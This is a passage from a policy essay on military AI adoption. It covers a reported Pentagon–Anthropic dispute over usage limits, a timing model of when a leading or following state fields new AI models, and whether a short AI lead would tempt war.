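The leader can speed up its own adoption of AI without having to stop anyone else. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon continually retrain new models on fresh field data, with automatic safety checks, so that commanders get the models while they are still ahead of rivals' models. This may be the hardest of the measures because the obstacles are inside the leader's own government.

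### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to stop using some of the best models available to it. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth did not want a supplier to set such limits. The resulting ban on Anthropic's models led to months of contradictory orders.

In mid-July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for their weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month, it told them to disregard the instruction for now. Meanwhile, the NSA had kept its access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Senior officials there argued that repairing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without it. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks.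 One recently departed official said that giving it up would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

Hegseth made a serious argument that a commander cannot plan around a tool if its maker might object to a mission. European governments have much the same worry about Washington. But a company may know its model's faults better than its customers do, and agreeing on a limit before a war is less disruptive than having the model fail during the fighting.

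American forces still had frontier models during the dispute, since other companies were supplying them and the NSA never stopped using Mythos. But the dispute took up time and attention. Contractors had to plan for removing software that they were then allowed to keep, and any office choosing a model had to guess whether it would still be legal in six months. This delay arose because private companies own the leading American models and the government has to bargain for their use, not because of any Chinese company or export rule.

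### When the follower fields first

Suppose a rival matches each of the leader's AI models eight months later but needs only six months to field its own, while the leader needs 18. If the leader's model is ready in month 0, its forces have it in month 18. The rival has its equivalent in month 8 and fields it in month 14, four months before the leader. The rival fields first whenever its lag in models is shorter than the difference in fielding times, which here is 12 months.

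If the delays stay the same, this happens with every new generation. The leader keeps inventing first, and its troops keep getting each capability four months later than their opponents. Small changes in the delays can reverse the order:

| Change to the example | Who fields first |
|---|---|
| None | Rival, by 4 months |
| Distillation cuts the rival's lag from 8 months to 4 | Rival, by 8 months |
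| The leader's forces get new models 3 months before their release | Rival, by 1 month |
| Chip controls raise the rival's lag from 8 months to 12 | Neither |
| The leader cuts its fielding time from 18 months to 9 | Leader, by 5 months |

The example assumes that both sides benefit equally from the same capability. But a force that fields a model in six months may have tested it less and may have too few chips to run it for everyone.

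The eight-month lead is close to CAISI's estimate, and security approval in the United States can take up to 18 months. The six months for the rival is a guess. To improve these values, the Pentagon could record when the company finished each model, when the model passed security approval, when the first unit used it in an exercise, and when half the units that needed it had received it. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models should already require some of these records. For China, analysts could use military purchasing notices, reports of exercises, and the versions of software found in captured or exported weapons. Private tests of Chinese models would help measure how far they trail American ones.

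### A lead that is too short to fight over

A short lead may tempt its holder to use it before it disappears, but the size of the lead also matters. In the power-shift model, with combined war losses of 0.2, a lead that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60% is not worth fighting over, because losing the lead would take away only 0.1, less than the war would destroy. The lead would have to raise the chance above 70% to make war worthwhile.

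A short lead is also hard to use in a large war because it may end before forces are in place. The US Army once took longer to build up a field army in Europe than a four-month lead in models would last. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, a far larger advantage than a few months' lead in AI, and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. However, it had also just finished a world war and had few bombs at first.

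Cyber attack is the main exception, because a state with a better model can start searching a rival's networks within days. It can do a great deal of damage in four months, so a short lead is most tempting in cyber.

If the follower expects to catch up soon, it has less reason to strike and may prefer to bargain. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, says that Chinese officials seem more willing to discuss limits on AI than on nuclear weapons or missile defence, because they see a gap that may favour the United States. That willingness could fade as the gap closes. It also depends on both governments judging the gap correctly, but the evidence they can see most easily, the scores of released models, is the least useful for judging what their forces can do.
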